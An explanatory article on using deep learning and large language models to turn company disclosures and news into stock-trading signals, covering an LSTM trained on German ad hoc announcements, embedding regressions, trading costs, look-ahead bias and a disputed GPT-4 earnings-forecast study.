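# Deep learning in financial decision support: reading disclosures and investor sentiment, and the risks of opaque trading signals

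## How text becomes a trading signal and how a signal is judged

Financial decision support is software that helps investors choose which securities to buy, hold or sell. Much of the information investors use is text, such as company reports, announcements, news stories and social media posts. Over the past decade or so, researchers and trading firms have applied deep learning to this text, using neural networks with many layers that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. More recently they have turned to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of it and can then do many tasks on request. These systems usually produce a trading signal, a number for each security that is meant to predict whether its price will rise or fall. People disagree about whether such signals predict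 prices well enough to be profitable, and about the use of opaque models, whose output nobody can trace to reasons that a person can follow and check.

### From announcement to order

Suppose a German pump manufacturer publishes this before the market opens: "We are lowering our profit forecast. Demand has weakened and the closure of one plant will cause losses, but we expect a strong recovery." German law requires listed companies to tell investors about such events in statements called ad hoc announcements.

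A system that trades on the announcement has two main parts, as Kraus and Feuerriegel (2017) describe in *Decision support from financial disclosures with deep neural networks and transfer learning*. The prediction engine turns the words into numbers and the numbers into a forecast, which is either an expected return in percent or a label, up or down. The trading engine combines the forecast with market conditions and the portfolio's current holdings, runs risk checks and chooses a position. If the forecast for the pump maker is minus 2%, it might choose to sell all 20,000 of the fund's shares, or half of them. An order then goes to the exchange, often in slices so that the sale does not push the price down.

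People may be involved at several points along this path, or at none. In a fund with human managers, the path usually ends with the forecast, which a manager reads alongside the announcement before deciding whether to trade. France's markets regulator, the AMF, found in *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026) that fund management companies use AI mainly for data analysis, for compliance and to assist managers in their decisions. In other cases, the forecast feeds an algorithm that also sends the order. Deloitte, the consulting firm, describes both arrangements in its summary of work by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. Even when nobody is involved along the path, people have already decided which past announcements the model learned from, how strong a forecast must be to trigger a trade, and how large a position may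 grow.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a November 2026 *Financial Times* report that the Chinese news site Phoenix summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The rule presumably excludes ordinary trading algorithms, which have sent orders without individual human approval for decades. The boundary between the two kinds of program is not obvious.

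The pump maker's announcement is one kind of disclosure, a document that a company publishes for investors, either by choice or because it must. The American equivalent is the form 8-K, which a listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually within four business days of a major event such as a merger or the departure of its chief executive. Other disclosures are published on a regular schedule. The annual report (form 10-K in the United States) contains audited accounts, a list of risks and management's discussion of the year, and can run to hundreds of pages. The quarterly 10-Q is shorter, and its accounts are unaudited. Around the same dates, executives hold earnings calls, where they present results and answer analysts' questions. News stories and social-media posts are not disclosures, but people who build trading signals use them at least as much.

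Systems extract different information from different kinds of text. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes one that asks 27 fixed questions about every 10-K, records each answer as a confidence score between 0 and 100, and uses a linear regression on the scores to rank the stocks. Another combines the audio of earnings calls with the transcripts to forecast how much a price will swing, but not in which direction. For headlines and posts, the output is usually cruder, a label of positive, negative or neutral.

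### Why public text should be worthless, and why it may not be

The pump maker's announcement is public, which makes it hard to profit from. Under the semi-strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis, prices adjust to new public information. If the lower forecast makes the company worth 3% less, shareholders will lower their asking prices until the share price has dropped by 3%. A signal that arrives after that earns nothing, even if it is correct.

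Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all available information, because then nobody would earn anything by gathering it, and so nobody would gather it. Prices must lag enough for traders to recover the cost of that work. Investors also have limited attention. In a 2009 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found that the immediate price response to earnings announcements was 15% weaker on Fridays than on other weekdays, and the delayed response was 70% stronger. The Friday news was just as public, but fewer investors seem to have been paying attention.

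Arbitrage, which here means trading against a price that one believes to be wrong, is also costly. An investor who wants to bet against a stock she does not own must borrow the shares, pay a fee and withstand losses if the price rises before it falls. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1997 that most arbitrageurs manage other people's money, and that clients tend to withdraw it after losses, just when the mispricing is widest. A wrong price can therefore persist for a while, and its correction appears as drift, in which the price keeps moving in the same direction after its first reaction to the news.

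Most text signals are designed to capture drift. But the costs that keep other traders from removing it also fall on whoever trades on the signal, so a pattern can be real in the data even if no one can profit from it.

### Tone, mood and the counting of words

A reader would call the pump maker's announcement gloomy, and that gloom is the tone of the text. Investor sentiment is the degree to which investors in the market are more optimistic or pessimistic than the facts justify. People have confused the two since computer scientists named the measurement of tone "sentiment analysis."

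Investor sentiment can be measured without text. In 2006, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler built an index from six market quantities, including the number of companies going public, the first-day rise in their share prices and trading volume. Small, young, volatile and unprofitable companies later earned lower returns than other stocks when the index was high, and higher returns when it was low. These companies are the hardest to value, so investor mood can affect their prices the most.

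Paul Tetlock joined the two traditions in 2007. He used a dictionary from Harvard psychologists to count words by category in a daily *Wall Street Journal* market column from 1984 to 1999, and condensed the counts into a measure of pessimism. After an unusually pessimistic column, the Dow Jones index tended to do worse the next day, by about 8 basis points (a basis point, or bp, is one hundredth of one percent) for a typical swing in the measure. Most of the loss reversed within the week. If the column had carried news about what companies were worth, prices would have stayed down. A researcher who looks only at the first day cannot distinguish a passing mood, which produces a dip and a recovery, from news that the market absorbs slowly, which produces drift.

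Tone also doesn't determine which way a price will go. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a strong jobs report, which can lift shares when investors hope for growth and lower them when investors fear that the central bank will raise interest rates. The pump maker's shares might rise on its gloomy announcement if the market had expected worse. Zhang and Zhang also describe an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the market. They got the direction right 51.5% of the time, about 45% of them lost money, and 16% went bust.

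For a long time the standard way to measure tone was to count words from a list. If the list marks "weakened", "closure" and "losses" as negative and "strong" as positive, the announcement has three negative words and one positive. A common formula subtracts the negative count from the positive count and divides by the total of the two, which gives (1 − 3) / (1 + 3) = −0.5. Anyone can check this by hand, unlike the results of most later methods. But the opening sentence, about the profit forecast, contains no listed words and so doesn't affect the score, although it is the sentence most likely to move the price.

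The word list also has to suit the subject. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald showed in 2011 that almost three quarters of the "negative" words that the Harvard dictionary finds in 10-K reports, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", are not negative in finance. They compiled separate lists of negative, positive, uncertain and litigious words for financial English, and these lists became the usual benchmark for newer methods.

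Counting words from a list ignores their order, however good the list is. Kraus and Feuerriegel give the example "The decision was not good; it was actually quite bad". Swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the meaning but leaves every word count the same. Bag-of-words models in machine learning have the same problem, although they learn a weight for each word from past price moves instead of using a fixed list. Counting pairs or triples of words captures "not good" but misses a qualification two sentences away. This limitation is a reason to use neural networks that process words in sequence.

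### How to judge a signal

The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the direction right. Kraus and Feuerriegel, surveying earlier systems that forecast prices from news, found that accuracy was usually only marginally better than 50%, and often on just a subset of the data. Even that small margin can overstate a model's skill. In their own sample of German announcements, price rises outnumbered falls by 9%, so a program that always answered "up" would be right about 52% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of rises and the share of falls that the model predicted correctly. The program that always answers "up" gets 100% of rises and 0% of falls, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

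Some measures that engineers borrow from general forecasting can make a forecast look accurate even when it is useless for trading. Zhang and Zhang observe that if a model predicts that tomorrow's closing price will equal today's, its average error will be tiny, but the forecast gives no reason to buy or sell.

A second problem is what the price move should count as. If the pump maker's shares fall 4% on a day when the whole market falls, part of the drop has nothing to do with the announcement. Researchers therefore work with the abnormal return, the security's return minus the return that the market's movement would lead one to expect:

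abnormal return = stock's return − (a + b × market's return)

Here b is how strongly the stock usually moves with the market, and a is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. With b at 1.2, a near zero and the market down 1%, the expected return is −1.2% and the abnormal return is −2.8%. Kraus and Feuerriegel estimate a and b from the 20 trading days before each disclosure, which is a small sample for two unknowns, so any single abnormal return is fairly noisy.

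The usual way to judge a signal as an investment is to build a long-short portfolio, which buys the securities the signal favours and sells short those it disfavours, so that general market moves largely cancel out. One model that Zhang and Zhang review, StockGPT, forecasts each stock's return for the next day from past returns. Its portfolio buys the top tenth of stocks and shorts the bottom tenth, and on paper it earned an average of 119% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 6.5. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 10% a year with a volatility of 20% has a ratio of 0.5, close to what broad share indexes have achieved over long periods, so 6.5 is high enough to be suspicious. Zhang and Zhang say the result is subject to constraints, and note that many studies of daily long-short trading assume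 there are always enough buyers and sellers of small stocks at the modelled price.

A portfolio can also earn a high return without skill if it is exposed to the market as a whole, or to a style such as growth stocks, in years when these do well. Statisticians therefore regress its returns on the returns of such factors. The return that the factors don't explain is called alpha, and investors read it as evidence of skill. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (ESMA, 2025) applies this measure to funds. According to Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, it found that funds that state they use AI have had no significant advantage in alpha over the rest since 2022. The comparison is imprecise because funds that use AI without saying so are counted among the rest.

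Nearly all the published figures come from backtests, which simulate how a trading rule would have performed on past data. A backtest must use only information that was known at the time of each simulated trade. It must also cover a long enough period. Zhang and Zhang report that hedge funds commonly want at least one full market cycle, including a boom and a slump. Two widely used research datasets, however, cover about one year each, and another covers about two.

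### The break-even sum

Much of the argument over these signals comes down to a sum that fits on one line. Suppose a model gets the direction right with probability p, the price moves by m either way, and each trade costs c in fees and in the gap between the price one sees and the price one gets. The trader gains m with probability p and loses m with probability 1 − p, so:

expected gain per trade = p × m − (1 − p) × m − c = (2p − 1) × m − c

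With p = 55% and moves of 1%, the gain before costs is 0.10 × 1%, or 10 bp. A cost of 10 bp wipes it out entirely. Setting the gain to zero and solving for p gives the accuracy a model needs just to break even, 50% + c / 2m:

| Size of move | Cost 5 bp | Cost 10 bp | Cost 20 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 1% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 3% | 50.8% | 51.7% | 53.3% |

These costs are realistic. Zhang and Zhang measured the extra cost of trading the roughly 2,000 smaller American companies in the Russell 2000 index during the last half hour of five trading days in October 2025. The median was about 10 bp and the mean about 20 bp. Five days is a small sample, and a fund making large trades would pay more. They also show that a strategy earning 0.30% a day returns about 113% over a year of 252 trading days, but only about 65% if costs take 10 bp off each day.

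The bottom row of the table shows why company announcements are attractive. Half of the abnormal returns in Kraus and Feuerriegel's sample lay outside the range from −1.7% to +2.7%, and when moves are that large, trading on even a weak forecast can cover its costs. But much of the move may be over before an order reaches the exchange, and only what is left counts as m.

The calculation also assumes that right and wrong calls involve moves of the same size. A model that is right 60% of the time, but gains 0.5% when right and loses 1% when wrong, loses an average of 0.1% per trade before costs. But a small edge is worth having if it can be repeated, since a net gain of 5 basis points a day on the whole portfolio comes to more than 12% a year.

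### Use in 2026

It is hard to say how many firms trade this way, because regulators' surveys cover AI in general. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% have AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks with some independence) supporting human decisions, 46% have agents that act within fixed rules, and 2% have agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expect to have agents executing trades within a year. Across the EU, firms described 836 uses of AI to ESMA in 2025, and *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists only 19 in portfolio optimisation, 10 in algorithmic trading and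 3 in high-frequency trading. Use in trading appears more common among proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money. The Dutch regulator AFM surveyed 36 of them in early 2025 for *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026). Of these, 26 used AI or planned to within a year, and of those 26, 62% forecast prices with it and 65% used it to tune their trading algorithms.

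## A neural network trained on German company announcements, and its successors

In 2017, Kraus and Feuerriegel found only a couple of earlier attempts to apply deep learning to financial text. The one closest to theirs used only headlines and discarded announcements after which the price hardly moved. They tested whether a network that processes whole announcements, word by word in order, forecasts prices better than methods that count words. Researchers have since moved on to other kinds of network, but like Kraus and Feuerriegel, they still train first on a much larger body of text and test only on later text.

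### Splitting the announcements by date

The experiment started with 13,135 ad hoc announcements that German companies had published in English. To reduce noise, Kraus and Feuerriegel removed companies whose shares cost less than €5. They also removed announcements from days without trading, leaving 10,895 announcements. The network forecast either the direction or the size of the price move, for the plain return and the abnormal return.

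Kraus and Feuerriegel trained on the first 80% of the period (8,716 announcements) and tested on the last 20% (2,179). Some earlier studies had drawn their training and test cases from the same years, which can leak later information into a backtest. This problem is called look-ahead bias. Kraus and Feuerriegel give the example of Lehman Brothers, the bank that failed in 2008. A program trained on announcements from 2010 learns to associate the bank's name with bad news, so it will appear to predict the collapse if it is tested on cases from 2008.

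### How the network processes a text

Each word first becomes a list of 12,444 numbers, one for every distinct word in the announcements, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. In these lists, "loss" is no closer to "deficit" than to any other word. Some versions of the network therefore use embeddings, shorter lists of 30 to 100 numbers, arranged so that words with similar meanings have similar lists.

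A recurrent neural network takes in the words one at a time. At each word, it combines the word's numbers with its state, a list of numbers computed from the earlier words, to produce a new state. It uses the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) at every step, so the text can be any length. After the last word, a final layer turns the result into a forecast.

However, each step partly overwrites the state. Suppose a word's trace fades by a tenth at each step. By the end of an average announcement, which has 169 words, less than a ten-millionth of the first word's trace would be left. Training has the same problem, because the correction for a wrong forecast has to travel back through the same steps.

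Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It passes a second list of numbers, the cell state c, from word to word. In the version that Kraus and Feuerriegel used, three gates control this list. A gate is a small layer of the network that takes the current word and the previous output and returns numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate, f, sets how much of each entry in the cell state to keep. A further layer proposes new values, the candidate, and the input gate, u, sets how much of them to let in:

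c_i = f_i * c_(i−1) + u_i * candidate_i

Here i is the word's position, and * multiplies the lists entry by entry. The output gate, o, then sets how much of the cell state goes into the output, h_i = o_i * c_i, which feeds the gates at the next word.

Suppose that one entry of the cell state tracks how good or bad the outlook is in the pump maker's announcement. In a real network the entries rarely have such a tidy meaning. After the sentences on the lower forecast and the plant closure, the entry is −0.8. The word "strong" then produces a candidate value of +0.7. If the forget gate is at 0.9 and the input gate at 0.2, the new value is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.58. The promise of a recovery makes the entry less negative but not positive, whereas a word count would score "strong" the same wherever it appeared. A forget gate that stays at 0.999 preserves about 85% of an entry through the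 rest of an average announcement.

The gates' weights start at arbitrary values. Training repeatedly compares the network's forecasts with actual returns and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Kraus and Feuerriegel trained the network on shortened announcements to see whether it used the later parts of a text. They measured its error in forecasting abnormal returns as a root mean square, which penalises large misses heavily. The error was 6.16 percentage points with only the first sentence, 6.11 with the first 100 words and 6.02 with the full text, compared with 6.21 for guessing the average every time. The first 50 words did slightly worse than the first sentence, so some of these differences are probably noise, but the full text gave a lower error than every excerpt.

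### Pre-training on American filings

The network has more than 500,000 weights, but the German training announcements contain only about 1.5 million words, which is very little text for learning financial English. Kraus and Feuerriegel therefore used transfer learning, in which a network first trains on a related task and carries its weights over to the real one. They trained the network to predict price movements from 34,782 American 8-K filings from 2010 to 2013, which total 139.1 million words. They then trained it on the German announcements, starting from those weights instead of random ones.

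The 8-K filings and the German announcements differ a good deal. An 8-K filing averages about 4,000 words, and only 7,239 of the 12,444 distinct words in the German announcements occur in the filings. The embeddings of the other words had to start from random numbers. The whole job took about 22 hours on one computer with eight processor cores.

The table gives balanced accuracy on the 2,179 test announcements. The figures come from the paper's tables and differ slightly in places from those in its text. A random forest averages many decision trees, and ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Both models took word counts as input.

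| Method | Plain return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ridge regression | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Random forest | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| LSTM | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| LSTM with word embeddings | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| The same, pre-trained on 8-K filings | 0.571 | 0.583 |

The best LSTM was right a little more than 57% of the time on plain returns and 58% on abnormal ones, 2.4 and 3.8 percentage points ahead of the best word-count method. With a test set of this size, chance alone shifts balanced accuracy by about one point in either direction. The LSTMs clearly beat guessing and very likely beat counting words, but the gain from pre-training (0.8 and 1.7 points) is less certain. The simple recurrent network, which has no gates, did worse than the random forest.

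On abnormal returns, the LSTM's lead over ridge regression is smaller when measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen rise than to a randomly chosen fall. The best LSTM in the table had an AUC of 0.568, and ridge regression had 0.562. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUC does not depend on where the program draws the line between "up" and "down", so much of the LSTM's advantage in balanced accuracy may come from a better-placed line.

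The results for forecasts of size were similar. For abnormal returns, the best LSTM reduced the mean squared error by 6.1% compared with always guessing the average, and the best word-count method reduced it by 2.4%. But the average absolute error fell only from 3.13 to 3.10 percentage points. Squaring gives most of the weight to very large moves, so the network presumably did best on a few dramatic announcements. The sample includes mergers and bankruptcies, which Kraus and Feuerriegel kept because a live system could not filter them out.

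### Could an investor have earned the predicted return?

An investor acting on the network's forecasts probably could not have profited from most of the price changes it predicted. Kraus and Feuerriegel used daily prices and did not state when the return begins. They kept only announcements from trading days, which suggests that they used the publication day's return, measured from the previous day's close. Suppose a pump maker's shares closed at €50, the announcement came out at 7:30 the next morning, and the shares opened at €48.20 and closed at €48. The day's return is −4%, so a network that predicted a fall was correct, but an investor who sold at the opening price avoided a loss of only 0.4%.

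In *The Information Content of News Embeddings*, Chun He (2026) measured this split for American stocks, using Dow Jones headlines from 2004 to 2025. After an analyst downgrade, the price had fallen by an average of 2.91% by the first market opening at which an investor could act on the news, and it fell by another 0.25% over the following day. After upgrades, the gains were 2.31% and 0.22%. The later move was larger after bad earnings news, when the price fell by 1.05% before the opening and 0.40% over the next day. When earnings had risen, the initial gain of 0.93% partly reversed. A model can therefore distinguish good news from bad accurately and still predict the next price move poorly.

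Kraus and Feuerriegel illustrated the value of small improvements with a portfolio that trades on 200 disclosures a year, each of which moves the price by 5%, but they did not simulate any trading. They put the gain at 10% a year with 51% accuracy. The break-even formula gives 20%, or 0.02 × 5% = 0.10% per trade over 200 trades. Both figures hold only if the investor captures the full 5%, and a cost of 10 bp per trade would wipe out the gain.

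### Feeding the network single words

Kraus and Feuerriegel acknowledged that the network was a black box and tried to see what it had learned. They fed it each positive and negative word on Loughran and McDonald's list as if the word were a complete announcement, and used the forecast as the word's score. "Achieve" scored +0.338, "adequately" +0.284 and "advantage" +0.256. "Absence" scored −0.176, and "abuse" only −0.034.

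In these examples the signs of the scores agree with the human labels, which is reassuring, and the scores could help to build a word list based on market reactions instead of opinion. But the probe tests words in isolation, so it can't show how the network uses context, which is its supposed advantage. The network also hadn't trained on one-word announcements, so its forecasts for them are extrapolations. Nor can the scores explain why it forecast a fall for a particular company. Later researchers have better tools for that, which are described in "Looking inside a model that reads financial text".

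### Earnings announcements and the size of the move

Meursault (2019), in *The Language of Earnings Announcements*, trained a related network on 128,317 announcements of quarterly results by American companies between 2005 and 2017. The network's first layers pick out short phrases, distinguishing "net income" from "operating income", for example. Gated layers, a simpler relative of the LSTM, then take account of word order. The network predicts the size, but not the direction, of the price move over the three days around the announcement.

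For companies that the network had not trained on, the text explained 11% of the variation in the size of the move. The best single group of numerical variables, the size of the moves around the company's earlier announcements, explained as much. All the numerical variables together explained 18%, and adding the text raised this only slightly. Meursault estimates that about 10% to 13% of the information in the text was missing from the numbers, which is a little over one percentage point of the variation.

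Two features of the design limit what an investor can conclude from the result. The three-day window includes the market's first reaction, so the 11% measures how informative the text is and is little guide to what a trader could earn from it. Meursault also split the data by company rather than by date. The network trained on some companies' announcements from the autumn of 2008 and was tested on other companies' announcements from the same months, so it could learn which phrases were typical of a turbulent quarter. Kraus and Feuerriegel had split their data by date to prevent this kind of leak.

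Meursault also computed how much each sentence contributed to the prediction. Sentences about losses contributed most. Sentences about the components of earnings, such as sales and expenses, contributed more than those about the bottom line. The beginnings of documents contributed more than the ends.

After an earnings announcement, share prices have historically drifted in the direction of the earnings surprise, the gap between reported and expected profit, but this effect has weakened a great deal over the years. In 2023 Meursault, Pierre Liang, Bryan Routledge and Madeline Scanlon built a measure of surprise from the text of earnings calls, without the reported profit figure, and found that it still predicted returns after the call.

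### A language model and a regression

The same year Kraus and Feuerriegel published their paper, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a text together and calculates for each word how much weight to give to every other. Transformers can train by guessing hidden or upcoming words, so at this stage they can use almost any text and need no price data. Kelly, Xiu and Chen (2024), in *Expected Returns and Large Language Models*, count about 500 billion training examples for GPT-3, thousands of times the length of the 8-K filings. Transfer learning, once a supplement, became the main part of training, and the LSTM fell out of use.

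Yifei Chen, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu used this to build a simple trading signal in three steps. Their paper has gone through several versions up to 2026.

1. A pre-trained language model processes a news article about one company. Inside the model, every piece of a word has its own list of up to several thousand numbers. The average of these lists is the article's embedding.
2. A ridge regression relates the embeddings of past articles to the returns that followed, return on the next day = a + b × embedding, with one coefficient in b for each number in the embedding. Returns are so noisy that an ordinary regression with thousands of coefficients would mostly fit accidents. The penalty on large coefficients holds this in check.
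3. Each day the regression gives a forecast for every company in the news. The portfolio buys the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the fifth with the lowest.

Only the regression, not the language model, is trained on returns, and anyone can refit it in moments. Others have gone back to adjusting the language model directly, as in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Stock Return Prediction Using Newsflow* (2024). Another approach is to ask a chatbot whether a headline is good news, which requires no training on returns (see "ChatGPT rates news headlines"). Kelly and colleagues compare asking a chatbot to fishing with a rod and their own method to fishing with a net, since a regression can pick up patterns that nobody thought to ask about.

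They tested the method on Reuters news from 16 stock markets in 13 languages. Models from BERT (2018) to Llama 2 (2023) beat word lists and older word embeddings, larger models beat smaller ones, and combining models worked best. In her comments (*Discussion*, 2024), Sophia Zhengzi Li of Rutgers Business School put the portfolio's Sharpe ratio at about 1.5 after costs of 10 basis points for large stocks and 20 for small ones. That is good but not outlandish. Kelly also heads machine learning at the investment firm AQR, so he has a professional interest in such methods and presumably some reason not to publish the best ones.

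Li asked whether the profit comes in the first minutes after nine in the morning, when large orders are hard to fill. She also proposed a tougher benchmark from her earlier research to test whether a model's grasp of language adds anything. This strategy ignores the text and buys the stocks whose prices rose most when their news came out. From 2000 to 2019 it earned 34% a year with equal amounts in each stock, and 25% with amounts in proportion to company size.

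Similar work on Chinese news used six language models and a combination of them. The portfolios earned between 35% and 67% a year depending on the model, according to ABFER's *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China* (2024). That range matters because an investor would have had to choose a model before knowing the results.

### What the regression picks up

Chun He also ran the most rigorous test of the method so far. It rebuilds the procedure using American headlines, forecasts each year with a regression fitted only to earlier years, and measures returns from the first market opening after the news. It then compares these forecasts with ones based on simple averages. RavenPack, a data vendor, sorts headlines into categories such as "analyst upgrade" or "insider purchase", 873 of them in this sample. The competing forecast for a new headline is the average next-day return after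 headlines in its category over the previous eight years, adjusted towards the average of related categories where examples are few.

In the table below, the rank correlation measures how well the order of the forecasts matches the order of the returns on an average day. The portfolios are long the top tenth of stocks and short the bottom tenth, and are rebalanced daily.

| Signal | Rank correlation | Sharpe ratio, equal amounts | After costs | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size | After costs |
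|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category averages | 3.33% | 6.35 | 2.50 | 2.30 | −0.72 |
| 38 broad groups and direction words | 2.88% | 6.36 | 2.27 | 2.04 | −0.97 |
| Llama 2 embeddings | 2.67% | 4.97 | 1.24 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 2.41% | 4.92 | 0.79 | 1.21 | −1.58 |
| Loughran-McDonald word list | 1.08% | 2.11 | −1.42 | 0.40 | −2.63 |

The embeddings did far better than the word list, as Kelly and colleagues had found, but the table of averages did better still. The method in the second row is simpler still, combining 38 broad topics with a rule that looks for ten pairs of words such as "up" and "down" or "raise" and "cut". A regression has to estimate the difference between an upgrade and a downgrade from noisy returns, and does so imperfectly, whereas the categories already separate the two. People drew up those categories, possibly with some hindsight about what moves prices,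 so the cruder 38 groups are a useful check.

Combining embeddings with the category averages still raised the Sharpe ratio before costs from 6.35 to between 6.8 and 6.9, and embeddings ranked stocks much better than the averages did on news about revenue. But someone who has to justify a trade would have reason to start with the table of averages, because any reader can use it to look up why a headline got its score.

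Trading costs matter at least as much as the choice of signal. When the portfolio held equal amounts of each stock, which gave small companies a large share of it, some profit remained after costs. When it held stocks in proportion to their size, as a large fund more or less has to, every method in the table lost money after costs. Rebalancing more slowly helped only a little.

### Old news and the model's memory

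The test period begins in 2004, but the training text of Llama 2 runs to September 2022. A model trained on later articles about a company's success may place that company's name near favourable words, and a regression can pick up this association. Splitting the data by date, as Kraus and Feuerriegel did, does not help, because the language model has already been trained on text from after the split.

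One answer is to use language models trained only on older text. Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu built such models for *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). With a model that had seen nothing from the test period, the next-day strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 4.50 before costs, against 4.97 with Llama 2, so memory of the test period cannot account for most of the next-day result.

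The matter is less settled over longer periods. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, averaged the embeddings of all articles about a company in a month. The company's industry and 132 of its known characteristics predicted about 10% of the variation in these embeddings. They removed that part and called the rest "pure news". A long-short portfolio built on pure news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 between 1996 and 2022, against 1.4 for the strongest of the known patterns they compared it with. The signal predicted returns up to 18 months ahead. They conclude that investors take far longer to digest news than previously thought.

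Chun He doubts this reading. In a rebuilt version of the strategy, Llama 2's embeddings of articles more than three years old still produced a Sharpe ratio of 1.96 in the following month. Investors are unlikely to need three years to react to an article. The embeddings may instead reflect lasting company features associated with higher returns, or the model's memory of which companies later did well. Two models with less or no such memory had Sharpe ratios of 0.43 and 0.21, neither distinguishable from zero. Llama 2's own ratio drops to 0.04 in the period after its training text ends.

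Didisheim and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the chronologically consistent models. They found weaker results that still exceeded every other known pattern, and they point out that these models are less capable. The full monthly strategy also held up after Llama 2's cutoff, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.57 for 2023–2025, although by then the returns came mostly from the current month's news rather than older coverage. This test covers only 35 months, too few to say how much of the 18-month effect will last.

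## GPT-4 reads company accounts, and the dispute over the result

In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4 only the figures from a company's accounts, had it write an analysis, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for professional analysts. The researchers have since withdrawn the paper from the preprint server arXiv, and another team that tried to reproduce the result found that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

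### Accounts without a name or a date

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one day, and an income statement lists its sales, costs and profit over a period. Kim and colleagues took both statements from Compustat, a database of company accounts, for the fiscal years 1968 to 2021. They kept only companies with a fiscal year ending on 31 December, assets above $1 million and a share price above $1. That left 150,678 sets of accounts from 15,401 companies.

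Each set of accounts contained two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements, always in the same layout. The researchers removed the company's name and replaced the years with t, t−1 and t−2. GPT-4 received one set at a time, with no text and no mention of the industry, and had no training on past cases. It had to forecast whether earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) would rise or fall.

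GPT-4 was prompted to act as a financial analyst and write out its work in steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It first described notable changes in the accounts. It then chose and calculated financial ratios, stating each formula before filling in the numbers, and explained what the ratios meant for the business. Finally, it gave a forecast, up or down, with a paragraph of reasons, the expected size of the change (large, moderate or small) and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

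Suppose GPT-4 is given the pump maker's accounts. Sales rose from €900 million to €960 million, but operating profit fell from €81 million to €67 million, so the operating margin dropped from 9% to 7%. Inventory grew from €150 million to €192 million, so the company now sells its inventory five times a year instead of six. An analyst would infer that costs are growing faster than sales and that unsold pumps are piling up. GPT-4 would probably write something similar and forecast a fall in profit.

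### Sixty percent, compared with what?

To compare GPT-4 with human analysts, Kim and colleagues used the 39,533 cases since 1983 in which at least three analysts had published a forecast. They checked whether the median forecast was above or below the latest year's earnings.

| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Same direction as last year | 49.1% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.3% |
| Analysts, within a month of the results | 52.7% |
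| Always "up" | 56.3% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | 56.7% |
| Analysts with the best record the year before, within a month | 56.8% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.4% |

Kim and colleagues list the share of cases in which earnings rose among their descriptive statistics, but they do not use it as a benchmark. That share is the accuracy of a program that always predicts a rise, without looking at the accounts. The analysts' first forecasts were less accurate than this program, so GPT-4's lead of almost eight points over the analysts is a smaller achievement than it seems. GPT-4 beat the program by about four points, which is still a real gain over so many cases.

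Nearly all of GPT-4's advantage came from the step-by-step prompt. When the researchers showed it the accounts and just asked for a direction, it did no better than the analysts. The choice of model mattered just as much. On a random fifth of the full sample, GPT-4 was right 61.1% of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 59.2% and the older GPT-3.5 only 52.3%. GPT-4 and Gemini, though built by different companies, gave opposite forecasts in only about 6% of cases, so investors who relied on both would have gained little diversity.

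GPT-4 helped most where analysts' forecasts were likely to be most biased, which Kim and colleagues estimated from features such as a company's size and debt. In the quarter of cases with the most expected bias, for a given analyst forecast, an earnings increase was 34 percentage points more likely when GPT-4 predicted one. In the quarter with the least, the difference was only 7.5 points. But losses and volatile earnings hurt GPT-4's accuracy more than the analysts', perhaps because analysts can find out why a company lost money.

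### A network trained for the task

Analysts are easy to beat if their forecasts are biased, so Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with a neural network built for this one task. Its inputs were 59 financial ratios and similar variables from a 1989 study by Jane Ou and Stephen Penman. They retrained it for each forecast year on the previous five years, so its training data never included the year it was forecasting. Over the full sample, the network was right 60.5% of the time and GPT-4 60.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, was right 52.9% of the time.

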